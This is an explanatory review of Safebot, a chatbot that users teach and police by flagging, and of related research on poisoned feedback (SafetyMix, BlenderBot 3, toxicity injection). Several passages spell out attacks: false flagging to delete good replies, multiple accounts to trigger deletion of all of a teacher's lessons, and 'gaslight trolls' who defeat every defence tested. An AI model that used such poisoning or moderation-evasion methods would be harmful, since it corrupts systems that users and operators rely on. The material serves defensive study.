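The rules don't specify whether one person can change a reply's counter more than once. If so, a malicious teacher could protect an insult by triggering it 100 times without complaining. Other users would then have to make ten complaints in a row to start an investigation. A false flagger could ask the library chatbot for the library's opening hours three times, complain about the good reply each time, and wipe out the credit from 30 satisfied users. That person would then decide whether the reply was offensive, because Safebot questions only the user whose complaint brings the counter to zero.

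Safebot would next invite the attacker to teach a replacement. This matters because users of the 2021 version can normally teach a reply only when Safebot has no match for what they said. In the pilot, users could teach with sentences such as "If I say how old are you? say I am 24 years old", whether or not Safebot already had an answer. Chkroun and Azaria dropped this method because people found it hard to use. Without it, an attacker would find it harder to overwrite a good answer directly, but could still get the answer deleted and then replace it. The screen would probably stop a crude insult but would be much less likely to stop "We are closed until further notice".

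The rule that deletes all of a user's lessons allows an easier attack. Suppose a librarian has taught the chatbot 200 replies, most of them with high counters, and added two new ones this morning. An attacker with two accounts can complain about only the new replies, which have almost no credit. One complaint from each account could be enough to get both marked as offensive. If two marks trigger the rule, Safebot also deletes the 200 older replies, including those that hundreds of people have accepted. If the rule required three marks, all from different users, the attacker would need three accounts.

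Some of these weaknesses have simple fixes. Safebot could count each person only once per reply, and could exempt well-used replies when it deletes everything a user has taught. Neither fix would stop someone who can open unlimited accounts.

Chkroun and Azaria acknowledge that a large public version may need more protection. They suggest paying crowd workers to label suspicious users as malicious or credible, then training a model on those labels. Its inputs would include how often people had flagged a user's lessons, how often Safebot had used those lessons without complaint, and how often the user had flagged other people. Chkroun and Azaria expect malicious users to adapt to any defence, but hope that most will not bother if an attack takes more effort and achieves less.

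### Sharing lessons only among friends

Chkroun and Azaria also suggest limiting who receives each lesson. In one proposal, users choose a set of friends, and their version of Safebot uses only what they and those friends have taught. In another, the teacher decides whether a lesson is for the teacher alone, friends, friends of friends or everyone. An insult would then reach only the circle of the person who taught it, and opening more accounts would not spread it further unless people accepted those accounts as friends.

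Friends are also more likely to agree about what is offensive. A joke that one group enjoys may upset people of another age or culture, and users of a single shared Safebot would disagree about whether to delete it. But a small group teaches fewer replies and flags fewer bad ones, so its malicious set would grow even more slowly. An operator could reduce this problem by sharing the malicious set among all groups while keeping the good replies private, although one group's false flags could then block lessons in every other group.

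### Giving children an older version

Chkroun and Azaria imagine putting Safebot inside a toy, such as a talking parrot. They suggest giving children a slightly older version, because replies that have lasted a while, or that people have used several times without complaint, are more likely to be safe.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) proposes the same kind of delay for copies of Wikipedia that developers use to train language models. A malicious edit stays out of the copy if moderators find it before the delay ends. Wikipedia's volunteers took more than an hour to undo about 32% of the edits they reverted, so even a delay of one day could help. That figure leaves out bad edits that nobody noticed, which no fixed delay would catch.

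The right delay for a chatbot's reply depends on how often people ask the question it answers. If one in twenty people flags Karl's insult and a single flag removes it, 59 people must receive it before there is a 95% chance that it is gone. At forty parking questions a month, this takes about six weeks. The delay might be only a day for a common question and several years for a rare one. Releasing a reply to children after a set number of uses would therefore be safer than releasing it after a set number of days. Those uses should come from different people, or a malicious teacher could supply them all.

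Software developers have recently adopted waiting periods for a similar reason. Willison (2026) lists seven tools for installing shared software that added or improved such an option between September 2025 and February 2026. In July 2026 the software platform GitHub made a three-day wait the default in Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* says that the community usually catches malicious versions of popular software within hours, but warns that waiting does little against harmful code that lies dormant. A chatbot has a similar weakness if it has learned a bad reply to a question that nobody has asked yet.

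The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that waiting works only because other people use the bad version first. If everybody waited, nobody would find the problem. With Safebot, adults would test replies for children, often without knowing it. This seems easier to justify than letting strangers' computers get infected, since an insult usually does little harm to an adult and may do more to a child. But adults would still receive every bad reply that the screen missed.

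The essay instead recommends a central queue that holds new material back from everyone while automatic tools and volunteers check it. Some Wikipedia editions already hold back edits from newcomers and people without accounts until a trusted user approves them. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) studied 17 language editions that had introduced this system. The system was very effective at keeping low-quality edits from becoming visible. Some evidence suggested that it discouraged people without accounts from contributing, but its side effects were moderate at most.

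With a queue, Safebot would show new replies only to adults who had agreed to test them. The third pilot participant, who knew she might encounter abuse and enjoyed correcting it, would have been a good candidate.

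## Testing Safebot with 192 people

For their 2021 paper, Chkroun and Azaria tested Safebot with 192 people, after a pilot with four. They recruited the participants, 101 men and 91 women with an average age of about 42, through Mechanical Turk. They wanted to see whether people would teach Safebot, correct it and enjoy talking to it, and whether it would refuse offensive lessons.

### Two phases and two chatbots

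The researchers compared Safebot with the "reckless-bot", a version without the investigation state. Users could complain to the reckless-bot, but it never removed anything in response.

In phase one, 93 people talked to the reckless-bot, which started with no replies. Each had to say at least ten sentences and could continue as long as they liked. Together they taught it 564 sentence–reply pairs, some rude. The researchers copied this dataset into Safebot so that both chatbots would begin phase two with the same good and bad replies. They then randomly assigned new participants, 52 to Safebot and 47 to the reckless-bot. Everyone filled in a questionnaire after the conversation.

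Nobody could flag anything in phase one, so Safebot's malicious set was still empty when the 52 people arrived, and the chatbot could not yet refuse any lesson. By then it had been using the oldest replies for some time. The first four participants taught 22 replies, which the chatbot used 314 times, or about 14 times each. Later lessons were used much less, so a malicious user who arrives early can reach far more people than one who arrives late.

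There was only one copy of each chatbot, and everyone who used a copy could change it for later users. Random assignment does not fix this weakness. If the third person taught Safebot an insult, that could have lowered dozens of later ratings. Chkroun and Azaria used Student's t-test, which assumes that each rating is independent of the others. To separate the effect of flagging from the chance effect of one abusive user, they would have needed several copies of each chatbot, each with its own group of users.

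### Few people accepted the invitation to be malicious

The instructions warned participants that some future users might be malicious and invited them to "Feel free to take the role of a malicious or nasty user". Only 16 people (8.3%) did. One of them taught the chatbot to call people terrible humans if they said they disliked the colour blue. A participant who declined wrote in the comments, "I am not going to teach a computer offensive or derogatory speech".

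The figure of 16 covers both phases. If these people were spread evenly, about eight took part in phase one and about four talked to Safebot in phase two, which is too few to test whether Safebot refuses bad lessons. Chkroun and Azaria do not report how many offensive lessons it refused, although this was one of the things they set out to test.

People make far more attacks when they are assigned the malicious role than when they are offered it. The malicious user in the 2018 pilot, who had no choice of role, taught 52 lessons, while participants in the larger experiment taught between four and five each on average. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, told 324 paid workers to "make the AI behave badly". The workers made 38,961 attempts, about 80% of which came from roughly 50 people. Most said they enjoyed the task and felt they were helping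 to make AI less harmful.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), however, quotes people in the field who call red-teaming "rather unsavory work" and "mentally taxing", and notes that there is little research on its psychological effects. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) adds that red-teamers have to produce harmful content as well as look at it. Ganguli and colleagues warned their workers about this and encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate. Researchers running an experiment like Safebot's would also have to warn the honest participants, who receive the insults.

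Paid volunteers may not behave like the public. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations between American adults and BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. They classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety program had flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this measure, which they call relatively arbitrary, 26% of the conversations were adversarial, although nobody had asked the users to misbehave. Abusing a chatbot is different from teaching it to abuse others, but the gap between 26% and 8.3% suggests that Safebot's users were unusually polite.

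Researchers could instead test Safebot with people who have posted toxic comments. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots held 553 conversations with such people, some of whom tried to manipulate or demean the bots. Keeping their attention might be difficult, though. Half of those conversations had three or fewer messages from each side, whereas Safebot's participants had to say at least ten sentences.

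In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem by using chatbots to play both the honest and the malicious users. They judged that experiments on people at the scale they needed would cost too much and raise ethical concerns. This gave them as many attackers as they wanted, but their simulated honest users did not flag anything.

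### What users removed

The people who talked to Safebot correctly marked nine replies as offensive and five as unrelated. Other users had repeatedly marked two users' lessons as offensive, so Safebot deleted everything those two had taught.

The experiment's most solid result is that ordinary people objected to bad replies in their own words, answered Safebot's follow-up questions, and got the replies removed. But Chkroun and Azaria do not report how many marks were wrong, so nobody can calculate the precision. They also do not report how many other lessons Safebot deleted along with the two users' offensive ones, or whether any of those were harmless.

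The study's other figures allow a rough estimate of how often people flagged replies. Participants in phase two said 19.1 sentences each on average, and the chatbots had no suitable reply to 26.5% of them. If the Safebot group was typical, its 52 members received about 52 × 19.1 × 0.735 = 730 stored replies. The nine offensive replies they flagged would be 1.2% of these, and could be nearly all the offensive replies they saw or only a small part. Users may also have made complaints that were not counted, since under Safebot's published rules a complaint about a well-used reply only lowers its counter.

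### How people rated the two chatbots

Participants rated six statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). These are the averages for phase two:

| Statement | Safebot | Reckless-bot | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interaction was interesting | 5.40 | 4.79 | Yes |
| The interaction was enjoyable | 5.35 | 4.72 | Yes |
| The chatbot is smart | 4.23 | 3.79 | No |
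| It used offending, spiteful language or hate speech | 2.11 | 1.74 | No |
| It used meaningless responses | 3.75 | 3.85 | No |
| I felt like I was chatting with a real human | 2.92 | 2.48 | No |

A difference is significant here if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the questions are independent, the chance that at least one of six comparisons will pass this test by luck is up to 26%. "Interesting" and "enjoyable" are also close in meaning, so the two significant results are hardly separate evidence.

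Still, Safebot's higher enjoyment ratings may not have been due to chance. In phase one, 93 people rated the reckless-bot 4.63 for interest and 4.71 for enjoyment, and the second reckless-bot group gave it very similar ratings. The Safebot group's ratings differed from both. One possible reason is that correcting Safebot felt like a mission, as the third pilot participant had said.

Few people did any correcting, since the 14 recorded marks came from at most 14 of the 52 users. If making these marks explained the whole difference in enjoyment, those 14 people must have rated Safebot about 2.3 points higher than they otherwise would have (0.63 × 52 / 14). The others could have benefited from the removal of bad replies, but the two groups gave almost the same score for meaningless responses. Someone may also have taught Safebot a few entertaining replies early in phase two, which could have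 affected the group's ratings because there was only one copy of each chatbot.

### Why did Safebot seem more offensive?

Chkroun and Azaria were surprised that participants rated Safebot as slightly more offensive than the reckless-bot, the version with no defence. They suggest that people who complained to Safebot spent more time discussing the offensive reply, while people who got one from the reckless-bot moved on to another topic.

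This is plausible, because Safebot asks a user who complains whether its reply was very inappropriate, and a few minutes later the questionnaire asks the same person about offensive language. But the difference of 0.37 points across all 52 users adds up to about 19 points, and at most nine people made the nine correct marks for offensiveness. To account for the difference, those people would have had to rate Safebot, on average, at least two points higher for offensiveness than they would have rated the reckless-bot after the same insult.

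The individual ratings and conversations could settle whether Chkroun and Azaria are right. If they are, Safebot users who never complained should have given it about the same score as the reckless-bot's users gave theirs, and those who did complain should have given higher scores than reckless-bot users who received equally rude replies. Comparing the complainers with *all* the reckless-bot users would be misleading, because people who complain have usually seen something worse than average.

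Another possibility is that Safebot really did give more offensive replies. One of its few malicious users might have taught it to answer a common question with an insult, which alone could explain the difference.

Chance is a simpler explanation. Chkroun and Azaria do not report how widely the ratings varied, but the results in the table give some idea. If the standard deviation, a measure of how far ratings typically lie from the average, was 1.2 points, the average ratings of two equally offensive chatbots would differ by 0.37 points or more in about one experiment in eight. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from Safebot being 0.1 points less offensive to 0.85 points more offensive, so a large benefit is unlikely, at least on this question.

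The experiment was also unlikely to detect a modest benefit. Participants gave the reckless-bot an average score of only 1.74, and the lowest possible score is 1, so Safebot could have improved on it by at most 0.74 points. If the true improvement were half that, or 0.37 points, an experiment of this size with the same standard deviation would produce a significant result only about a third of the time. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 165 people per group. Researchers can make this calculation before they recruit anyone, as *Model Behavior Specification by Leveraging LLM Self-Playing and Self-Improving* (2025) did for a study in which people rated chatbots. That study settled on 30 people per group because it was looking for a larger effect.

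### Opposite trends over time

Chkroun and Azaria also plotted the offensiveness ratings in the order people took part. Safebot's trend line went down and the reckless-bot's went up. They see this as a sign that Safebot was losing its offensive replies while the reckless-bot kept learning new ones.

That is what should happen if the defence works, but the trends are weak evidence for it. Even if the order of the participants made no difference, Safebot's line would fall and the reckless-bot's would rise in about one experiment out of four, because a trend line through scattered ratings almost always slopes one way or the other. Chkroun and Azaria do not give the slopes or their margins of error, so readers cannot tell whether these trends were stronger than chance would produce.

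The averages raise a further doubt. A straight trend line passes through the average rating at the midpoint of the sequence, so Safebot's falling line must have started above its average of 2.11, and the reckless-bot's rising line below its average of 1.74. But both chatbots had exactly the same replies at the start, so this initial gap of more than 0.37 points cannot have come from what they had learned. It probably came from differences between the first few participants or from the way Safebot handled their complaints. If Safebot's first users were unusually sensitive, its ratings would have fallen afterwards even without any flagging.

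### How to measure what gets through

A questionnaire records people's impressions of a whole conversation, but finding out whether community flagging protects users requires counting offensive replies. Chkroun and Azaria did not report what share of replies were offensive, how many people received each bad reply before its removal, how many malicious lessons Safebot missed, or how much good material it lost.

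An invented example shows how to calculate these. Fifty people use Safebot and try to teach it 200 lessons. Independent raters, who do not know which chatbot they are judging, later rate 20 of the lessons offensive and 180 harmless. Safebot refused 8 of the offensive lessons and stored the other 12. It gave users 800 stored replies, and 40 of these were offensive, all from the 12 offensive lessons it had stored.

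Users got six of the bad lessons removed, after people had received them 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 times. Nobody flagged the other six, which Safebot used 22 times. Of the harmless lessons, users wrongly flagged two, Safebot wrongly rejected three, and it deleted five more when it removed everything a suspected user had taught.

| What to measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies that were offensive | 40 / 800 | 5% |
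| Average number of times people received a bad reply before its removal | (1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 6) / 6 | 3 |
| Share of offensive lessons that Safebot neither refused nor removed | 6 / 20 | 30% |
| Share of harmless lessons lost | (2 + 3 + 5) / 180 | 5.6% |

The average of three uses before removal is less reassuring than it sounds because it excludes the six lessons that nobody flagged, which produced more than half of the offensive replies. Safebot's 5% rate of offensive replies should also be compared with the reckless-bot's rate. If the reckless-bot had given 64 offensive replies out of 800, or 8%, Safebot would have prevented about three offensive replies in every hundred.

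Chkroun and Azaria's code and data are public in merav82's GitHub repository *Safebot*. What a researcher could calculate from the data depends on whether they include records of the conversations. Chkroun and Azaria must have had these records, because they counted the sentences in each conversation and the uses of each reply, but their paper does not specify whether they published the records. With complete records, including refused lessons, a researcher could hire raters and calculate all four measures.

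Safebot's stored lessons alone would be enough for a more limited test, though they would not show how many people had received each insult. Raters could judge the 564 lessons from phase one and count how many of the offensive ones remained in Safebot at the end. The reckless-bot's copy should still contain the lessons that Safebot deleted, including any harmless ones. A researcher could also ask the final versions of both chatbots the same questions and compare their replies.

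Weeks and colleagues used fixed questions in this way. Their "response toxicity rate" is the percentage of inputs that get a toxic reply. In one test, they poisoned 1% of the conversations that a chatbot learned from, and it gave toxic replies to 0.2% of harmless inputs. When they poisoned 30%, the rate rose to 7.6%. The program they used to judge the replies had found only 65.9% of toxic texts in its test data, with a precision of 95.8%. If it made similar errors on the chatbot's replies, the true rate at 30% poisoning was nearer 11% (7.6 × 0.958 / 0.659).

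### What BlenderBot 3 shows about the missing number

Xu and colleagues measured what BlenderBot 3's users flagged and what they missed. Three paid raters judged each reply in a sample of the chatbot's replies, and the majority found 1.1% inappropriate. Users had flagged only 0.1% as inappropriate, and the raters considered 45.8% of those flagged replies good.

About 1,100 of every 100,000 replies were inappropriate by the raters' standard. Users flagged about 100, and the raters agreed that 54 of those were bad in some way, so these flags had a recall of at most about 5%. Users may have given some of the missed replies a thumbs-down for another reason, such as being off topic.

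Recall was even lower in adversarial conversations, where most of the offensive output occurred. The same calculation gives at most 2% for these and 9% for ordinary conversations. People who goad a chatbot into saying something offensive have little reason to report it. Safebot's users have more reason to, because an insult taught by one person reaches others who did not ask for it. That may partly explain why Safebot's participants flagged offensive replies about twelve times as often as BlenderBot's users did, on the rough estimate above. Safebot's participants had also just read a warning about malicious users, and they may have had more to complain about.

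The result also depends on who judges the replies and by what rule. In an early test of the same chatbot, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (*BlenderBot 3*, 2022) found that paid raters agreed with 79% of users' dislikes, where agreement meant that at least one of three raters disliked the reply. Xu and colleagues required a majority, and their raters agreed with only about half of the dislikes, although the two samples also differed in other ways.

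Automatic judges have the same problem. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) compared a list of offensive words, a trained safety classifier and Perspective, an online service that scores text for toxicity. The three largely differed in which chatbot replies they flagged as unsafe, and very few were flagged by all three.

Asking raters for more than a yes or no would preserve some of this disagreement. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), paid workers tried to provoke a chatbot and marked every reply as safe or unsafe. For each unsafe reply, they estimated how much of the population would consider it unsafe: almost nobody, less than 10%, less than half, or more than half. With such a scale, a test of Safebot could distinguish insults that nearly everyone wants removed from jokes that only a few people mind.

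### No later test

Nobody appears to have published another test of Safebot. Chkroun and Azaria described Safebot again in a January 2022 conference abstract, but with results from the same 192 participants. They had planned to release it as an extension to a home assistant, which would have brought in users who were neither paid nor invited to misbehave. No results from such a release seem to exist.

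## Simulated malicious teachers: the SafetyMix benchmark

Probably only about four malicious people talked to Safebot in the part of its experiment that tested the defences, but a simulation can include as many as the researcher wants. In August 2022, Ju and colleagues at Meta published SafetyMix, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing methods) in which honest and malicious users teach the same system. The users label short texts as safe or unsafe, and a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, learns from their labels.

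In SafetyMix, a model trained on all users' pooled labels checks for labels that seem wrong and for users who supply many of them. Users don't flag anything, and Ju and colleagues did not explore the idea of users policing one another. Their results are therefore indirect evidence about community flagging, but they are the most detailed available on whether a system should judge the contribution or the contributor.

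### The helpers and the trolls

The texts come from a pool of 30,000 that paid workers wrote for Dinan and colleagues' 2019 study of offensive messages. Half are standard messages. The workers wrote the other half, which Ju and colleagues call adversarial, to get past a filter. One text in ten is unsafe.

A SafetyMix training set has 200 texts, about ten from each user, and half the users are trolls. The honest users are called helpers. Ju and colleagues built these types by choosing which texts each user submits and how the user labels them:

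| User | Texts | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Standard, safe and unsafe | All correct |
| Troll | Standard, safe and unsafe | A set share swapped |
| Master troll | Adversarial, safe and unsafe | A set share swapped |
| Lazy troll | Standard, safe and unsafe | A set share random |
| Safe troll | Both kinds, safe and unsafe | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Both kinds, safe and unsafe | Always "unsafe" |
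| Gaslight troll | Adversarial, unsafe only | Always "safe" |

If ordinary trolls swap 80% of their labels, 40% of all the labels are wrong. If they swapped every label, half would be wrong, and the trolls' labels would be the reverse of the honest group's. It would then be impossible to tell from the labels alone which group was honest.

Half is a high proportion of trolls. On Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot 3, about a quarter of conversations were adversarial by the measure described earlier. Xu and colleagues saw much less adversarial behaviour in a small trial before launch than after journalists and social media drew attention to the chatbot.

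### How a model finds bad labels in its own training data

A model may memorise wrong labels during training, so it cannot reliably check the labels it was trained on. SafetyMix avoids this with k-fold prediction, in which the researcher divides the data into k parts. Ju and colleagues use three parts in their published instructions. They train one model on parts one and two and use it to predict labels for part three, then repeat this with two more models so that every text has a prediction from a model that was not trained on its label.

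The probability that the model gives to the user's label serves as a measure of the label's trustworthiness. If a user marks "Only idiots drive here" as safe and the model thinks it 90% likely to be unsafe, the label's trustworthiness is 0.1. The researchers can then clean the data in several ways:

- **Per-example removal** drops each text whose label the model disagrees with.
- **Per-user removal** counts how often the model disagrees with each user. If the share is above a threshold, it drops everything from that user, much as Safebot deletes all the lessons of a user whom others have repeatedly marked.
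- **The combined method** drops the suspicious users and also the suspicious texts of everyone else.

Ju and colleagues train a new model on the remaining examples. Developers normally use a second set of examples, the validation set, to decide when to stop training, and in SafetyMix the trolls have corrupted that set too. So they use the new model to clean the validation set, then train the final classifier using both cleaned sets.

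### Why a user's record helps

The models that check the labels are also trained on the trolls' labels, so they make many mistakes. Suppose they misjudge 30% of texts, close to the error rate of an undefended classifier in SafetyMix. Per-example removal would then throw away 30% of the helpers' correct labels and miss 30% of the trolls' wrong ones.

The model's mistakes partly cancel out over ten texts. The model would disagree with 30% of a helper's labels on average and 62% of a troll's (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). If the system removed everyone with at least five disagreements out of ten, it would remove about 15% of the helpers and about 87% of the trolls, assuming the model's mistakes are independent.

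This advantage depends on the length of the record, which trolls can keep short by opening new accounts. If each user had supplied two texts and the system removed users with two disagreements, it would remove only 38% of the trolls, along with 9% of the helpers.

### A score that mixes the text with its author

Per-user removal treats all of a person's contributions alike, although even a troll labels some texts correctly. Ju and colleagues also tested a softer method, which gives each text a score between its own trustworthiness and the average for its author:

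score = (1 − α) × trustworthiness of this label + α × author's average trustworthiness

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the author's record counts. The original paper's formula contradicts its remark about what happens when α = 0. Here, only the individual text counts when α = 0, and only the author's record counts when α = 1.

Suppose the borderline text "You drive like my grandmother" is marked safe. The model rates safe and unsafe as equally likely, so the label's trustworthiness is 0.5. Suppose also that α is 0.5 and the system removes anything scoring below 0.5.

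If the text comes from a helper with an average of 0.8, its score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, and the system keeps it. If it comes from a troll with an average of 0.3, its score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40, and the system removes it.

Clear cases can still outweigh a user's record. If the troll labels another text correctly and the model gives that label 0.9, the score is 0.60 and the text is kept. If the helper mislabels a text and the model gives that label 0.1, the score is 0.45 and the text is removed. Per-user removal would have discarded the troll's correct text and kept the helper's mistake.

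### Results with ordinary trolls

These are the shares of test texts that the final classifier misjudged:

| Training data | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% |
| Half trolls, no defence | 31% |
| Half trolls, per-example removal | 19% |
| Half trolls, combined method | 12% |
| Half trolls, perfect removal | 8% |

Perfect removal relies on the researchers' knowledge of which data is bad, which no real operator has. A classifier trained on the remaining data still has twice the error rate of one taught only by helpers, probably because it has fewer examples to learn from.

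Perfect removal lowers the error rate by 23 percentage points, per-example removal by 12, and the combined method by 19, so considering the user's record makes a large difference. But a classifier with a 12% error rate misjudges about one text in eight, three times as many as it would without the attack.

These results come from a training set of only 200 texts, which is small enough for a few trolls' labels to mislead the model that is supposed to find them. A modern operator could start with a language model that already recognises most ordinary insults, so its checks would depend far less on the trolls' labels. The gap between the methods might then be smaller, because there would be fewer mistakes to correct using the user's record.

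### Gaslight trolls defeat every method

With no defence, gaslight trolls raised the error rate to 21%, compared with 31% for ordinary trolls. None of the methods reduced the error rate caused by gaslight trolls, and several increased it.

This is probably because wrong labels outnumber right ones among the unsafe texts. Gaslight trolls supply about 100 texts, all unsafe and all marked safe. The helpers also supply about 100, but some of theirs are harmless. A model trained on two thirds of this data learns from many veiled insults marked safe, so it tends to accept that label when another gaslight troll gives it to a similar insult.

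Considering the user's record does not help either, because a gaslight troll's labels all agree with what the model has learned from other gaslight trolls. Helpers look suspicious instead. If a helper correctly marks "Ask Mrs Holt, she knows all about that" as unsafe, the model may classify it as safe and remove the label, along with some of the little accurate information the classifier had about insinuations.

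People reading these texts could do better, as could a model trained on other data, because neither would need to learn from the trolls what an insult is. Xu and colleagues found in 2023 that adding public collections of safe and unsafe messages to their chatbot data raised a classifier's accuracy on safety to 98.2%. However, they measured this on standard messages, which are easier to classify than a gaslight troll's.

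The more recent *Optimus* (2025) tested a defence against one of the attacks that Weeks and colleagues had simulated, in which the attackers chose toxic language that would get past filters. The defence reduced the chatbot's toxic replies to nearly zero and did better than the earlier study's own filter. But the attackers taught the chatbot through conversation, so the defence did not have to deal with false labels.

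### A check on real conversations

Ju and colleagues also tested their methods on 527 utterances from 81 conversations with BlenderBot 3. Scoring that took the user into account again did better than scoring each utterance by itself. These users had not followed any script for trolls, so the advantage is less likely to be an artefact of SafetyMix's design.

The test is still small. The conversations averaged 6.5 utterances, and a sample of 81 may include few or no people who used a rare tactic such as gaslighting.

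BlenderBot 3 went online in August 2022, the same month as the paper. In its launch announcement, Meta said it had developed algorithms to separate helpful feedback from harmful examples. It also reported that users flagged 0.16% of the chatbot's replies as rude or inappropriate. That figure is a poor measure of the chatbot's safety, since users left most of its inappropriate replies unflagged.

### BlenderBot 3x: the same method on real votes

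In 2023, Xu and colleagues trained BlenderBot 3x, an improved version of BlenderBot 3, on data from people's interactions with the original. The data Meta released with it includes more than 353,000 conversations and about 155,000 pieces of feedback. This provided a much larger test of per-user removal than the 81 conversations did.

The researchers first trained a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether people will consider a reply good or bad. They tried 94,428 votes from BlenderBot's users, then the same votes after per-user removal. As in SafetyMix, they dropped all of a user's votes if a model disagreed with too many of them. They also tried 22,928 labels from paid raters. Xu and colleagues measured these accuracies:

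| Labels used for training | Good or bad reply? | Safe or unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| Users' votes | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' votes after per-user removal | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Paid raters' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Paid raters' labels and cleaned votes | 89.2% | 87.6% |

Per-user removal improved accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on quality and by 0.3 on safety. The paid raters' labels were far more useful, although there were only about a quarter as many. Part of their advantage on quality may come from the test, since paid raters also supplied its correct answers. That doesn't explain their advantage on safety, where the test came from an older dataset. Adding the cleaned votes to the paid labels lowered accuracy on safety from 90.4% to 87.6%.

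The gain may have been small partly because the voters' records were too short. Only about 19% of the conversations contained votes, with an average of between two and three votes in each of those. Some people had several conversations and therefore longer records, but many records must have been well short of SafetyMix's ten texts.

Another reason is that there may have been few malicious voters to remove. Raters approved of 91.7% of the replies that users had liked in standard conversations and 80.9% of those liked in adversarial ones. They approved of only 76.6% of the replies that had received no vote in adversarial conversations, so users there still tended to like the better replies. Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback from these users was genuine. In SafetyMix, half of the users lie about a large share of their texts, whereas most of the bad votes on BlenderBot could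 have come from carelessness or honest disagreement, which are spread more evenly among users.

### Abusive users can still give honest feedback

If people who insult a chatbot often vote honestly, an operator has to decide whether to judge them by their votes or by their language. Meta's release includes a filter based on language, which drops every conversation in which any of the person's messages set off a safety classifier.

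A rule this strict can discard a lot of data. At a threshold of 1% flagged messages, one flagged message was enough to make any conversation of fewer than 100 messages count as adversarial, and 47% of BlenderBot's conversations did. Raters considered 55.2% of the human messages in those conversations good. These figures include conversations where the classifier flagged only the chatbot's messages, so Meta's filter would probably discard somewhat fewer conversations.

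Xu and colleagues used a narrower rule to train the full version of BlenderBot 3x. If a user had written something unsafe, they didn't teach the chatbot to imitate its replies in that conversation, even if the reward model had rated them as good. The chatbot may have responded agreeably to an abusive remark, and such a reply looks harmless only out of context.

Raters judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies to be good, compared with 85.3% for its predecessor, and the share of inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. But Xu and colleagues changed several things at once and did not test the rule about unsafe users separately, so the rule may have contributed little to the improvement.

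When they trained a smaller version to imitate everything people had said, the share of its replies that the reward model rated as good fell from 82.9% to 79.0%. Training directly on the votes gave 85.1%. Training a reward model on the votes and using it to label many more replies raised the share to 89.5%, and a better reward model raised it to 90.4%. Since the reward model also judged the results, these figures may overstate the gains.

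Training improved the small model's replies, but in the most adversarial conversations the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers raised it to 99.6% by adding examples they had written for the purpose, some showing polite refusals in unsafe conversations and others showing when *not* to refuse.

### Learning from many people or from long records

Two members of the SafetyMix team worked on a later Meta study of learning from real conversations. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used comments such as "Could you provide more details?" to produce better versions of a model's replies, then trained the model to prefer them. Without filtering, this improved its score by 2.5 percentage points on a test of what users want and by 3.3 on standard tests. When a reward model filtered out bad material, the gains were 23.4 and 17.7 points.

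That filter assessed the quality of each rewritten reply, not whether users were malicious. Careful checking of individual examples can evidently be very effective when the checker is trained on reliable data.

The study also found that a model learned more from 1,268 people who each contributed a little than from the same amount of data supplied by ten people. This is a problem for user-level detection, which works best when each person has contributed a lot. An operator who collects data from many people will have short records for most of them.

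### Estimating how far to trust each person

SafetyMix asks whether a user's labels agree with a model. More recent methods estimate a person's reliability in other ways.

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes showing users two replies, one from a stronger language model and one from a weaker one, and recording which they prefer. If 70% of careful people would prefer the stronger model's reply, a careful user should choose it about 70% of the time and someone who clicks at random about 50%. The system learns only from users who seem careful.

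This method needs a fairly long record of each user's choices. With ten choices, a rule that accepts anyone who picks the stronger model at least seven times would accept 65% of careful users and 17% of random clickers. With fifty choices and a minimum of 31, it would accept about 92% of careful users and 6% of random clickers. Cai and Li designed the method for careless users, not malicious ones. Someone who always chose the worse reply would probably fail the test, but someone who voted honestly on everything except one chosen falsehood would pass. The same tactic would work against SafetyMix's per-user methods.

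When several people judge the same replies, the system can compare their judgments. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They first use the votes to guess which reply is better. Then they estimate how often each person is right, use those estimates to improve the guesses, and repeat until the estimates stop changing much.

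Suppose three people who are right 60% of the time prefer reply A, and two who are right 95% of the time prefer reply B. If both replies were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of B are (0.4³ × 0.95²) / (0.6³ × 0.05²), or about 107 to 1. Weighting votes by reliability protects the system from a careless majority, but two attackers who first build up excellent records could also outvote several honest people.

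This is closer to community policing than SafetyMix is, because it checks people's judgments of the same item against one another. But the operator must show each item to several people, and someone who votes on a private conversation is usually the only person who sees the reply.

### Reversing a troll's labels

SafetyMix's methods discard trolls' labels, but labels from a troll who swaps 80% of them are quite informative, because reversing them all would make 80% correct.

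Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, developed a method that does this by learning a trust value for each contributor while training the reward model. The value becomes positive for people who usually agree with the reward model, moves towards zero for those who choose at random, and becomes negative for those who consistently oppose it. A negative value reverses the person's choices.

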